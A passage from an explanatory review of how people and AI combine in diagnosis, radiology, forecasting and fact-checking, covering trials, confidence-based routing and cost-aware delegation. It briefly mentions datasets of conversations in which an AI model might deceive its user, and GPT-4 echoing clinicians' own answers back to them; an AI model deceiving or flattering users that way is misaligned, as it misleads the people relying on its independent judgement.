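Some of the same researchers then tried a tool designed for collaboration. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 clinicians the same six vignettes and scored their answers with the same rubric. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case on its own, then set its diagnoses beside the clinician's, mark where the two disagreed, and criticise each suggestion.

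In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis first. In the other, 43 clinicians answered with their usual resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The unaided score comes from the second group's initial answers.

- clinicians with usual resources: 75%
- clinicians who answered before seeing the AI: 82%
- clinicians who saw the AI first: 85%
- AI alone: 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract

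Both groups clearly did better than unaided clinicians, so this is augmentation. The AI alone still had the highest score, so it isn't complementarity. The AI's lead over the aided clinicians was not statistically significant, but its score came from only 30 responses, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of about ten points between the two workflows, so a lead of a few points could easily go undetected.

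Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the design of the tool, since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. That may be right, but the new trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. Its clinicians were also more used to AI, with six of the 70 never having used generative AI, compared with eight of the 50 doctors in the earlier trial.

The clinicians who answered first were scored both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the rubric closest to a real decision, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

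The second opinion was less independent than the researchers intended. Clinicians in this group pasted their own answers into the chat with the case, and these seem to have influenced GPT-4's answers even though it was instructed to do its own analysis first. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat contained them, and 3% of the time when it did not. This is the double-counting problem from the previous section, but here the person's opinion influenced the AI's. For some participants, the AI was partly repeating what they had just typed, and nearly all participants said its recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

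### A newer model on the same six cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the six vignettes to o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They also gave it five vignettes about managing a patient's treatment. The table compares its median scores with those of doctors and GPT-4 in earlier trials.

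| Vignettes | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six on diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Five on management | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

On the management cases, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The newer o1-preview scored 89%, more than twice as high as either. Nobody gave doctors o1-preview's advice on these cases, so we don't know how close to 89% they would have scored with it.

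The diagnostic results are also limited by resting on only six vignettes. o1-preview scored an estimated 18.6 points higher than doctors with GPT-4, which would be a very large lead in practice, but the interval ran from −2.0 to 39.3. Recruiting more doctors wouldn't have narrowed it much, because the uncertainty comes largely from having six cases and one AI response to each. The trials by Goh and Everett used the same six cases, so if those cases suit language models unusually well, all three results share the bias.

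The vignettes have never been public, so the models can't have memorised them. But Everett and colleagues point out that language models train on a lot of text in this format, which may give them an advantage they wouldn't have with a real patient. The vignettes also leave out part of a doctor's usual job. Somebody has already asked the questions, examined the patient and chosen the tests, so the AI starts with everything the doctor would have learned from those steps.

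Goh and colleagues excluded both simple and very rare cases, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary patient would benefit from the AI's help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies in this field have used fixed text vignettes or similarly structured tasks. In this newer trial, the AI makes suggestions during a spoken consultation.

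### Real emergency patients

In a test closer to real practice, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 and two senior doctors the unedited records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and asked them to list likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, they mostly said they couldn't tell.

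| Share with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was largest when patients first arrived and their records contained the least information. By the time they were admitted, the AI was right about only two more of the 76 patients than the first doctor was.

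Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose symptoms were getting worse. The doctors thought the blood thinners were failing. The AI correctly suggested that the patient's lupus was inflaming the lungs. A doctor working with the AI could have checked this easily, since the history of lupus was in the record. Advice should help most in cases like this, but the study had no group of doctors who used the AI.

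The study's results also apply to a narrower task than some headlines suggested. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release's reference to emergency room decisions, because the doctors and the AI wrote second opinions from records and did not manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors are often deciding who needs treatment first or where to send a patient, and that the exact diagnosis may matter less for those decisions. Neither the AI nor the two doctors could see or hear the patient.

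### Deliberately wrong advice

None of these trials shows what happens when a strong AI is wrong, because it makes too few errors for a small trial to study. Researchers can address this by adding errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

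The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. Only three of the six vignettes had errors, so the loss on those was probably about twice as large, at 23 points, assuming that performance on the other three didn't change. The share of cases with the right top diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

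The trial demonstrates over-reliance, but it compared flawed advice with error-free advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone. The doctors evidently rejected some of it. If the planted errors made the top diagnosis wrong in all three affected cases, a doctor who copied every recommendation would have been right half the time, but these doctors were right in about three-quarters of cases.

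A study of mammograms found a much stronger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
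|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The clinicians in the previous section tended instead to reject correct advice, perhaps because they had committed to a diagnosis before seeing it. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 was artificial. A more reliable AI would mislead radiologists less often, though they would also have less reason to stay alert.

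### Radiologists, prostate scans and brain tumours

Radiology studies have larger samples, real images and a ground truth that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of an essay. For the largest study here, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had a cancer serious enough to need attention. Biopsies or surgery confirmed the cancers, and at least three years of follow-up confirmed their absence. Each reader judged 60 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's risk score and lesion map and once without.

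In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of cancer with only eight radiologists, but recorded how each one responded to the AI on each case. In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed each of 75 scans, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. At least a month later, they judged 100 scans, half of them repeats, with the AI's answer visible from the start. Before this second round, the researchers showed each radiologist how they had scored in the first round on their own and with the AI's help, and how the AI had scored alone.

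In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), 11 radiologists each looked at 100 brain scans taken without an injected contrast agent and predicted whether a tumour would light up if the patient received one. A later scan with contrast showed whether they were right. Radiologists don't normally make this prediction, but it matters because some patients can't safely have the injection.

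| Study | Measure | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twilt and colleagues | AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 |
| Chen and colleagues, first round | Accuracy | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, second round | Accuracy | Not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Ruffle and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 69.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a reader gets right. In every row with all three scores, the AI alone scored highest, followed by people with AI help and then people without it. Help from the AI closed about half of the gap between unaided people and the AI in the first two studies and just over a third in the last. The AI's lead over the aided radiologists was statistically significant in Chen and colleagues' second round but not in their first.

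### What the radiologists did with the advice

In the first round of the prostate study, the eight radiologists made 600 diagnoses. The radiologist was right and the AI wrong in 72 of them, an opportunity of 12%, and the AI was right and the radiologist wrong in 109. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would have scored 81.3%, so there was plenty of room for complementarity.

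The radiologists made little use of the AI's advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched in only 37 of 181 cases. In these disagreements, they rejected 73% of the AI's correct advice, and they were right 44% of the time when they overruled it. These figures are similar to those for the clinicians who fell short in the previous section, but this study used a real AI model and biopsies provided the ground truth for every test scan.

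Seeing figures that showed the AI beat them on average did not bring aided radiologists up to the AI's accuracy. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, they scored 65.7% in the first round and 64.7% in the second, while the AI scored 70.0%. Across the whole second round, they followed the AI somewhat more often than in the first, but when they disagreed with it they were right only 35% of the time. In the exit surveys, they rated the AI's accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second, despite having seen the figures by then. On a task this difficult, radiologists see the AI make many mistakes, and may remember those better than a table of averages.

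Pooling the radiologists' answers worked better. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists and settled ties by their stated confidence. The unaided radiologists' vote was more accurate than a single radiologist but did not beat the AI, while the aided radiologists' vote could. This fits the earlier arithmetic of voting, since the other votes can outweigh one radiologist's decision to ignore good advice. The radiologists' stubbornness may even have helped, because if all eight had copied the AI, their vote would have scored the same as the AI. However, the study used few radiologists and few scans, and a hospital using this method would need several radiologists for each patient.

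In the larger prostate study, readers changed their result from negative to positive, or the reverse, in 608 of 3,660 pairs of readings. About 60% of these changes were correct, judging by the cancer rates that Twilt and colleagues give for each kind of change, so the changes improved accuracy, but not by much. Some of them probably had nothing to do with the AI, since radiologists sometimes reach a different result when they reread a difficult scan a month later.

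Less experienced readers gained more. Their AUC rose by 0.053, compared with 0.018 for experts, and with the AI's help they did better than experts did without it. Most of the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and Twilt and colleagues had chosen an AI that had already performed well on patients from the same project, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

Results from other prostate studies vary. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no significant difference in diagnostic performance between aided and unaided readings. In *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) had four doctors read scans of 646 men. The doctors rarely gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI output, and more often corrected their own errors.

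In the best-known experiment on chest X-rays, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they had just read. Amin and colleagues later modelled this second mistake, known as correlation neglect. The researchers who ran the experiment have since published its data as Collab-CXR, with assessments by 227 radiologists of 324 past cases, so others can test ways of combining radiologists' judgements with AI predictions.

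### When the radiologist advises the AI

Ruffle and colleagues also tested the reverse, with radiologists assisting the AI. An algorithm took the AI's prediction and, where the AI was unsure, mixed in the radiologist's answer and stated confidence. The researchers used cases separate from those used for scoring to tune how unsure the AI had to be before the radiologist's answer counted, and how much weight that answer received. This reached a balanced accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 82.4% for the AI alone and 74.3% for radiologists who saw the AI's prediction and decided themselves.

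The same radiologists and the same AI scored almost ten points apart depending on how they were combined. This is the more convincing part of the result, and it suggests that the radiologists had useful information but lost more by overruling the AI when it was right. The better combination's gain over the AI alone is far less certain. It was about 20 more right answers in 1,100, and the confidence intervals largely overlap (79.1% to 89.1% and 77.4% to 87.4%). Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the combination missed slightly more of the tumours that lit up than the AI did alone.

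Radiologists read scans faster with the AI's prediction, taking 31 seconds per scan instead of 46. But they always read a scan unaided first and saw it again with the prediction within a week, so familiarity may explain some of the time saved and some of the gain in accuracy.

Results like these have led some doctors to question whether a physician should keep the final say. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a JAMA essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, physicians who correct it will probably make care worse. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis discussed in the previous section and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated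 cases. Two of the four have a stake in the outcome, as one runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

### Dermatologists who still beat the AI

In some specialties the best doctors still outperform AI, at least on some questions. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study, published in June 2026, that compared how 652 physicians and three AI systems sorted 1,117 skin lesions into nine diagnostic categories. The researchers deliberately included rare and unusual tumours.

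| Who diagnosed | Accuracy over nine categories |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with over ten years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, from images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data added | 66.3% |
| All physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under a year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older image-recognition network | 56.7% |

Extra information made PanDerm, a model built for dermatology, less accurate. The researchers attribute this partly to photographs more complex than those in its training data. Experienced dermatologists are used to working with such photographs and with the patient's history.

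The experts' lead was only two points, however, and it depended on the task. In telling benign lesions from malignant ones, PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for physicians overall. It correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions. Physicians raised more false alarms but missed fewer cancers, and the experts missed the fewest.

Those different kinds of error suggest that doctors and AI might complement each other, but the study did not test them together. PanDerm was 13 points better at naming the category than a physician in the first year of practice, so the same AI would be weaker than one doctor it advised and much stronger than another. The patients were largely of European ancestry, so the study provides little evidence of how well doctors or PanDerm would do on darker skin.

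### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, without an expert panel. Official US hurricane forecasts are an unusual case of skilled people working with a stronger AI in their real jobs, with lives at stake. Staff at the National Hurricane Center write these forecasts after consulting various computer models, which have included AI models since June 2025.

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted storms' strength about as well. The forecasters could have matched its accuracy on paths by copying its predicted paths.

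During the season, forecasters had many models and couldn't know which would turn out best, although the center already ranked DeepMind's among its best tools. Forecasts for the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so part of one season provides less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The comparison shows that forecasters predicted storm paths less accurately than the model, but not how much the model helped them, because there is no record of what they would have predicted without AI.

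People and AI now forecast world events about equally well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. The comparison didn't test professionals working with the bots.

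A tie is a good starting point for a combined forecast, because probabilities can be averaged in a way that yes-or-no answers can't. If two forecasts miss the outcome by a and b, the squared error of their average is

((a + b) / 2)² = (a² + b²) / 2 − ((a − b) / 2)².

The first term on the right is the average of the two squared errors, and the second reduces the combined error by an amount that grows with the disagreement. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 90% and the other 60%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085, while a combined forecast of 75% has an error of 0.0625. The 90% forecast is still more accurate on that question. But if the two forecasters are equally accurate over many questions, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either of them, as long as they sometimes disagree. For the professionals and the bots, the gain would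 depend on how far apart their forecasts were on each question, which can't be worked out from their overall scores.

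## Dividing the cases between people and the AI

Unlike averaging, which uses both answers on every question, routing has the AI decide the cases it handles well and people decide the rest. Nobody has to choose between their own answer and the AI's, the step where the radiologists in the previous section lost accuracy. But someone has to work out in advance which cases people should get.

### How routing works

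Most routers rely on the AI's confidence and follow the same steps:

1. The AI answers every case and gives a confidence for each answer.
2. Researchers take a set of cases with known answers, try different confidence thresholds, and keep the one that gives the highest combined accuracy.
3. On new cases, the router accepts the AI's answer if its confidence is above the threshold.
4. The router sends the remaining cases to people and uses their answers.

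The cases in the second step should be separate from those used for scoring. A threshold chosen and scored on the same cases looks better than it is, because it partly fits chance patterns in those cases.

The gain over the AI alone is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases).

The formula doesn't include overall accuracy, so people who are worse than the AI on average can still improve the result if they are better than it on the cases they receive.

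Shi and colleagues write the same gain in terms of errors, as the share of cases in which the router replaces a wrong AI answer with a right human one, minus the share in which it replaces a right AI answer with a wrong human one. In the 1,000 invented cases from the first section, only the person is right in 70 and only the AI is right in 170. A router that sent people 100 cases at random would on average send 7 of the first kind and 17 of the second, which would lower accuracy by 1 percentage point. If it sent 35 of the first kind and 20 of the second among its 100 cases, accuracy would rise by 1.5 points.

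### A fact-checker that knew when it was unsure

The clearest success is the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while the raters' majority label was right on 80.6%.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. Software discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs judged a sentence accurate and 13 inaccurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

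With a threshold of 0.62, that sentence would go to people. So did 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |

The second row is calculated from the overall scores. People also found the low-confidence sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by only 11 points, while the AI's fell by 32. On those 280 sentences, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI. Because these sentences made up 14.6% of the total, giving them to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from the AI's 87.7% to the observed 89.3%. The improvement was statistically significant and amounts to about 30 more correctly labelled sentences.

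The researchers fitted the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62. The same threshold gave 90.3% in a later round, when the raters had more practice, but that round used the same sentences, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new ones. Showing raters the AI's evidence for the low-confidence sentences raised the combined score to 91.3%.

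### Wider tests with smaller gains

Xu and colleagues tried routing on eight of their nine question sets, leaving out the one on which the AI was almost perfect. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, giving a confidence each time, and the researchers averaged the confidences for the most common answer. They used 40% of the questions to adjust these confidences and fit thresholds, then scored the routing on the other 952.

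The best routing rules reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The difference was four questions: three factual questions that could be answered by searching the web and one advanced science question. The researchers picked the best of several rules after seeing the scores, and they estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

Part of the reason is that the opportunity was only 8.9%. People were also no better than the AI where it was least confident. Xu and colleagues found that on 122 of the lowest-confidence test questions, the majority label scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. Many of the questions came from sets that are hard for anyone without specialist training, so low confidence often meant only that the question was difficult.

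Shi and colleagues aimed to give people more to correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Three people answered each item unaided, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The opportunity, described in the first section, was 12.7%.

They then tested 260 routing set-ups, each combining a dataset with an AI model, a way of measuring confidence and a way of adjusting it. Some confidence measures used the model's stated confidence, and others used how far five of its answers agreed. For each set-up they tried several rules, such as sending a question to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, or taking whichever answer had the higher confidence. Even when they chose the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

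Results were slightly better on all the test items combined. The table compares the three studies by their best result from routing questions to unaided people.

| Study | People's majority label | AI alone | Best routing | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, test items with Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

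In the last two studies, routing achieved less than a tenth of the gain that was theoretically available.

All three studies found gains on factual questions that people could look up. On one set of these, Shi and colleagues' routing raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. Xu and colleagues examined 12 such questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, and each needed only one search, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better when a question required several facts in sequence. Lookups suit routing because an ordinary person with a search engine can answer them reliably, even when the AI has made something up. But Google's Gemini scored 89.2% on the same questions as Sonnet, and routing added almost nothing to that.

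### Calibrated but uninformative confidence

Both later studies adjusted the AI's confidence to match its accuracy, but the confidence was often still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Confidence can be well calibrated across a mix of tasks without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within each task.

Suppose an AI answers 500 factual questions with 90% confidence in each and gets 90% right, then judges 500 conversations for deception with 60% confidence in each and gets 60% right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A randomly chosen right answer also has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, but only because confidence differs between the two tasks. Within each task, every answer has the same confidence, so a router that relies on confidence can only send people all of the conversations or none of them.

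Shi and colleagues found a milder version of this. After adjustment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points over all tasks together, but 14 to 18 within individual tasks. Adjustment also doesn't change the order of confidences within a task, so if the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, it still will be afterwards.

The problem was worst in deception detection. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence on three sets of conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The best method gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On one set, the model was right only 59% of the time, but its confidence stayed high.

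Repeating the question doesn't help if the AI makes the same mistake every time. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the AI and people decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On 39 unsafe tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs, while all three people correctly refused. Since both were unanimous, they counted as equally confident, and the router kept Sonnet's wrong answers because it was set to keep the AI's answer in a tie.

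Even a confidence score that identified the AI's errors would not be enough to decide which cases to send to people, since people may be wrong on the same cases. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's five answers were split, a sign of low confidence, and where either people or Sonnet were right but not both. On questions about different cultures, people were right in 33 of these cases and Sonnet in 17. On a set of reasoning problems, people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. Sending these low-confidence cases to people would therefore have improved accuracy on the cultural questions but reduced it on the reasoning problems.

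Routers can also go wrong by hardly using people. With Gemini, people could have corrected the AI on 418 test questions. Choosing whichever answer had the higher confidence captured 86 of these corrections. A fitted threshold sent only 54 of the 3,163 questions to people, which yielded 15 corrections. A more elaborate statistical rule always chose the AI, so it captured none.

Consulting a second AI is cheaper than consulting three people, but AI models tend to make similar mistakes. The correlation between Sonnet being right and Gemini being right was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Perfectly choosing between the two models' answers in each case would have given 74.9% accuracy. Perfectly choosing between the people's answer and either model's would have given at least 78.1%, even though people were the least accurate of the three.

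### No rule works on every task

Better confidence scores would help, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in 2024 that there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. Their "no free lunch" theorem for human-AI collaboration covers yes-or-no tasks in which the person and the AI each give a perfectly calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer. Unless the rule almost always follows the person or almost always follows the AI, on some tasks it will be less accurate than either of them alone.

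This can happen under the rule "follow whoever is more confident". In the invented task below, the AI's stated confidence is 75% on every answer, while the person's is 80% on half of the cases and 60% on the other half.

| Cases | Person right | AI right | Rule follows | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 100% | Person | 80% |
| Second half | 60% | 50% | AI | 50% |
| All | 70% | 75% | | 65% |

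The rule scores lower than either the person or the AI alone, even though both are perfectly calibrated. It follows the person on exactly the cases where the AI is never wrong. No one could detect this from the two confidences, because the AI's confidence is 75% in every case.

The one safe exception is a rule that lets one party overrule the other when that party is certain, because a perfectly calibrated judge who is certain is always right. A doctor who notices that the AI has analysed the wrong patient's scan could be in this position.

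Routing can still succeed under the theorem, but no rule is good for every task, so choosing one requires some knowledge of how the person and the AI compare on the same cases. Jain and colleagues had this knowledge because people had rated all 1,918 sentences, including the ones the AI was sure about. Such ratings are expensive to collect, and they go out of date when the raters gain experience or the developer replaces the model.

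### Predicting the best division

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose using only one experiment to choose how to divide the cases. People see the AI's prediction on every case, and the researchers use the results to estimate V(x), the probability that people answer correctly when told that the AI's estimated chance of "true" is x.

If the AI decides such a case itself, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy compares the AI's accuracy with people's accuracy, V, at each value of x and gives the case to whoever is more accurate. Economists would call V a sufficient statistic, because a designer who knows it doesn't need to know anything else about how people behave. People may be lazy, biased or overconfident, but V already includes the effect on their accuracy.

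The researchers tested this on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited through Prolific each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with a bonus for accuracy. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Estimated accuracy if a person decides after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
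| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was fairly sure. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the cases in between.

The researchers used V to predict how accurate several policies would be:

| Policy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |
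| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything after seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest after seeing its probability | 75.1% |

In the second stage, new participants tried out five policies: those in the table except full automation, and a simplified one in which the AI's probability took only three values. Each policy's measured accuracy was within 1.6 points of the prediction. This is good evidence for the method, although some policies differ in accuracy by less than 1.6 points.

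Dividing the cases accounted for nearly all of the benefit over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received was expected to add only another 0.3 points, because the AI was unsure about those cases and its probability gave them little information.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on why the AI arrived at it. This assumption is most likely to fail when the person and the AI have similar information, because both will then struggle with the same cases. In this experiment their judgements were only weakly correlated, probably because participants could look things up and GPT-4o could not.

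If the assumption holds, researchers can also work out the best policy for a newer AI without another experiment. They need only the new AI's probabilities, because V describes the people. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy sent people a much smaller share of the statements than before, though still a substantial one. Its expected accuracy was only negligibly higher than that of the AI alone. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the statements on which a much better AI is still uncertain could well be ones that people find harder too.

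### Rules in plain language

People can also decide for themselves where to trust the AI. In 2022 Vivian Lai, Samuel Carton and colleagues proposed conditional delegation, in which people write rules for when a model may act alone, and tested it on content moderation. For example, a moderator might let a model remove comments it rates as toxic if they contain a particular insult, and leave the others for human review. The moderator judges the model once for each kind of comment instead of once for each comment, which helps when a platform receives far more comments than its staff can read.

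Their randomised experiment used two sets of comments, one similar to the model's training data and one different from it. The results were promising because rules written by people could make the model's decisions more accurate. These rules don't depend on the model's confidence, so they can exclude a type of comment that the model confidently gets wrong, if someone has noticed the problem.

However, rules based on one set of tasks may not suit another. Shi and colleagues wrote rules from the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found. For example, people do better on simple lookups and at spotting emotional manipulation, while AI does better on long documents. They gave these rules to GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. On average over the eight datasets, this method scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could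 be due to chance.

The model also applied the rules inconsistently. One rule gave people the tasks that only require following a procedure carefully, and another gave the AI the tasks that require formal reasoning. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, the model changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzle as careful procedure when it assigned it to people and as formal reasoning when it assigned it to the AI.

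### Charging for people's time

So far, routers have been compared by how many answers they get right, regardless of how much work they give people. In the study by Jain and colleagues, each sentence sent to people received about five and a half ratings, at roughly 25 ratings an hour. That is 13 minutes of work per sentence and 61 hours for all 280. Routing produced about 30 more right answers, so each extra one took about two hours of human work. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, routing is worth the money only if correcting a wrong label is worth more than about $30.

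Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, build this cost into the decision. Their total loss for a case is:

- the loss from any error in the AI's answer, if the AI decides alone
- the loss from any error in the final answer, plus a cost c, if the system asks a person.

The system should ask a person when doing so reduces the expected loss from errors by more than c. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the AI's expected loss on Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences is 0.395 and people's is 0.287, so the system should ask people if c is below 0.108. As c rises, the system sends people fewer cases, until the AI decides them all. The value of c can also differ between cases, for instance if one type of scan needs a scarce specialist.

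Gao and colleagues train a model once, on records of people working with an AI, to predict the outcome of every available option, whereas an ordinary router would need a new threshold whenever the cost changed. One option is to use the AI's answer. The others are to show a person the AI's output in some form, ask for their answer, and combine the two answers in some way. The form matters because people's answers depend on what they see, which is what "impressionable" in the title refers to.

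When the system is in use, someone enters the current cost and how serious each kind of error is. The system calculates the predicted loss L for each option and chooses option a with a probability proportional to

exp(−τ · L(a)).

With a large τ, it nearly always chooses the option with the lowest predicted loss. A higher c adds to the loss of every option that involves a person but not to that of the AI-only option, so it chooses the AI alone more often, without any retraining.

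Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to the best in a chosen set for every combination of costs and errors they allow for. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training records contain enough examples of each option. In their tests, the system did about as well as the alternatives or better. The tests used simulated responses based on real data, recorded decisions by radiologists working with an AI, and house-price predictions, so they don't show how people would respond to the system in live use.

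### Labels that train and check other AI systems

Correcting a label can matter a lot when the label is used to train or test another AI. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters accept a false but plausible sentence, training rewards the chatbot for writing more like it. Developers also use people's labels to measure how often a model is wrong, so the same mistake can make the model look more accurate than it is.

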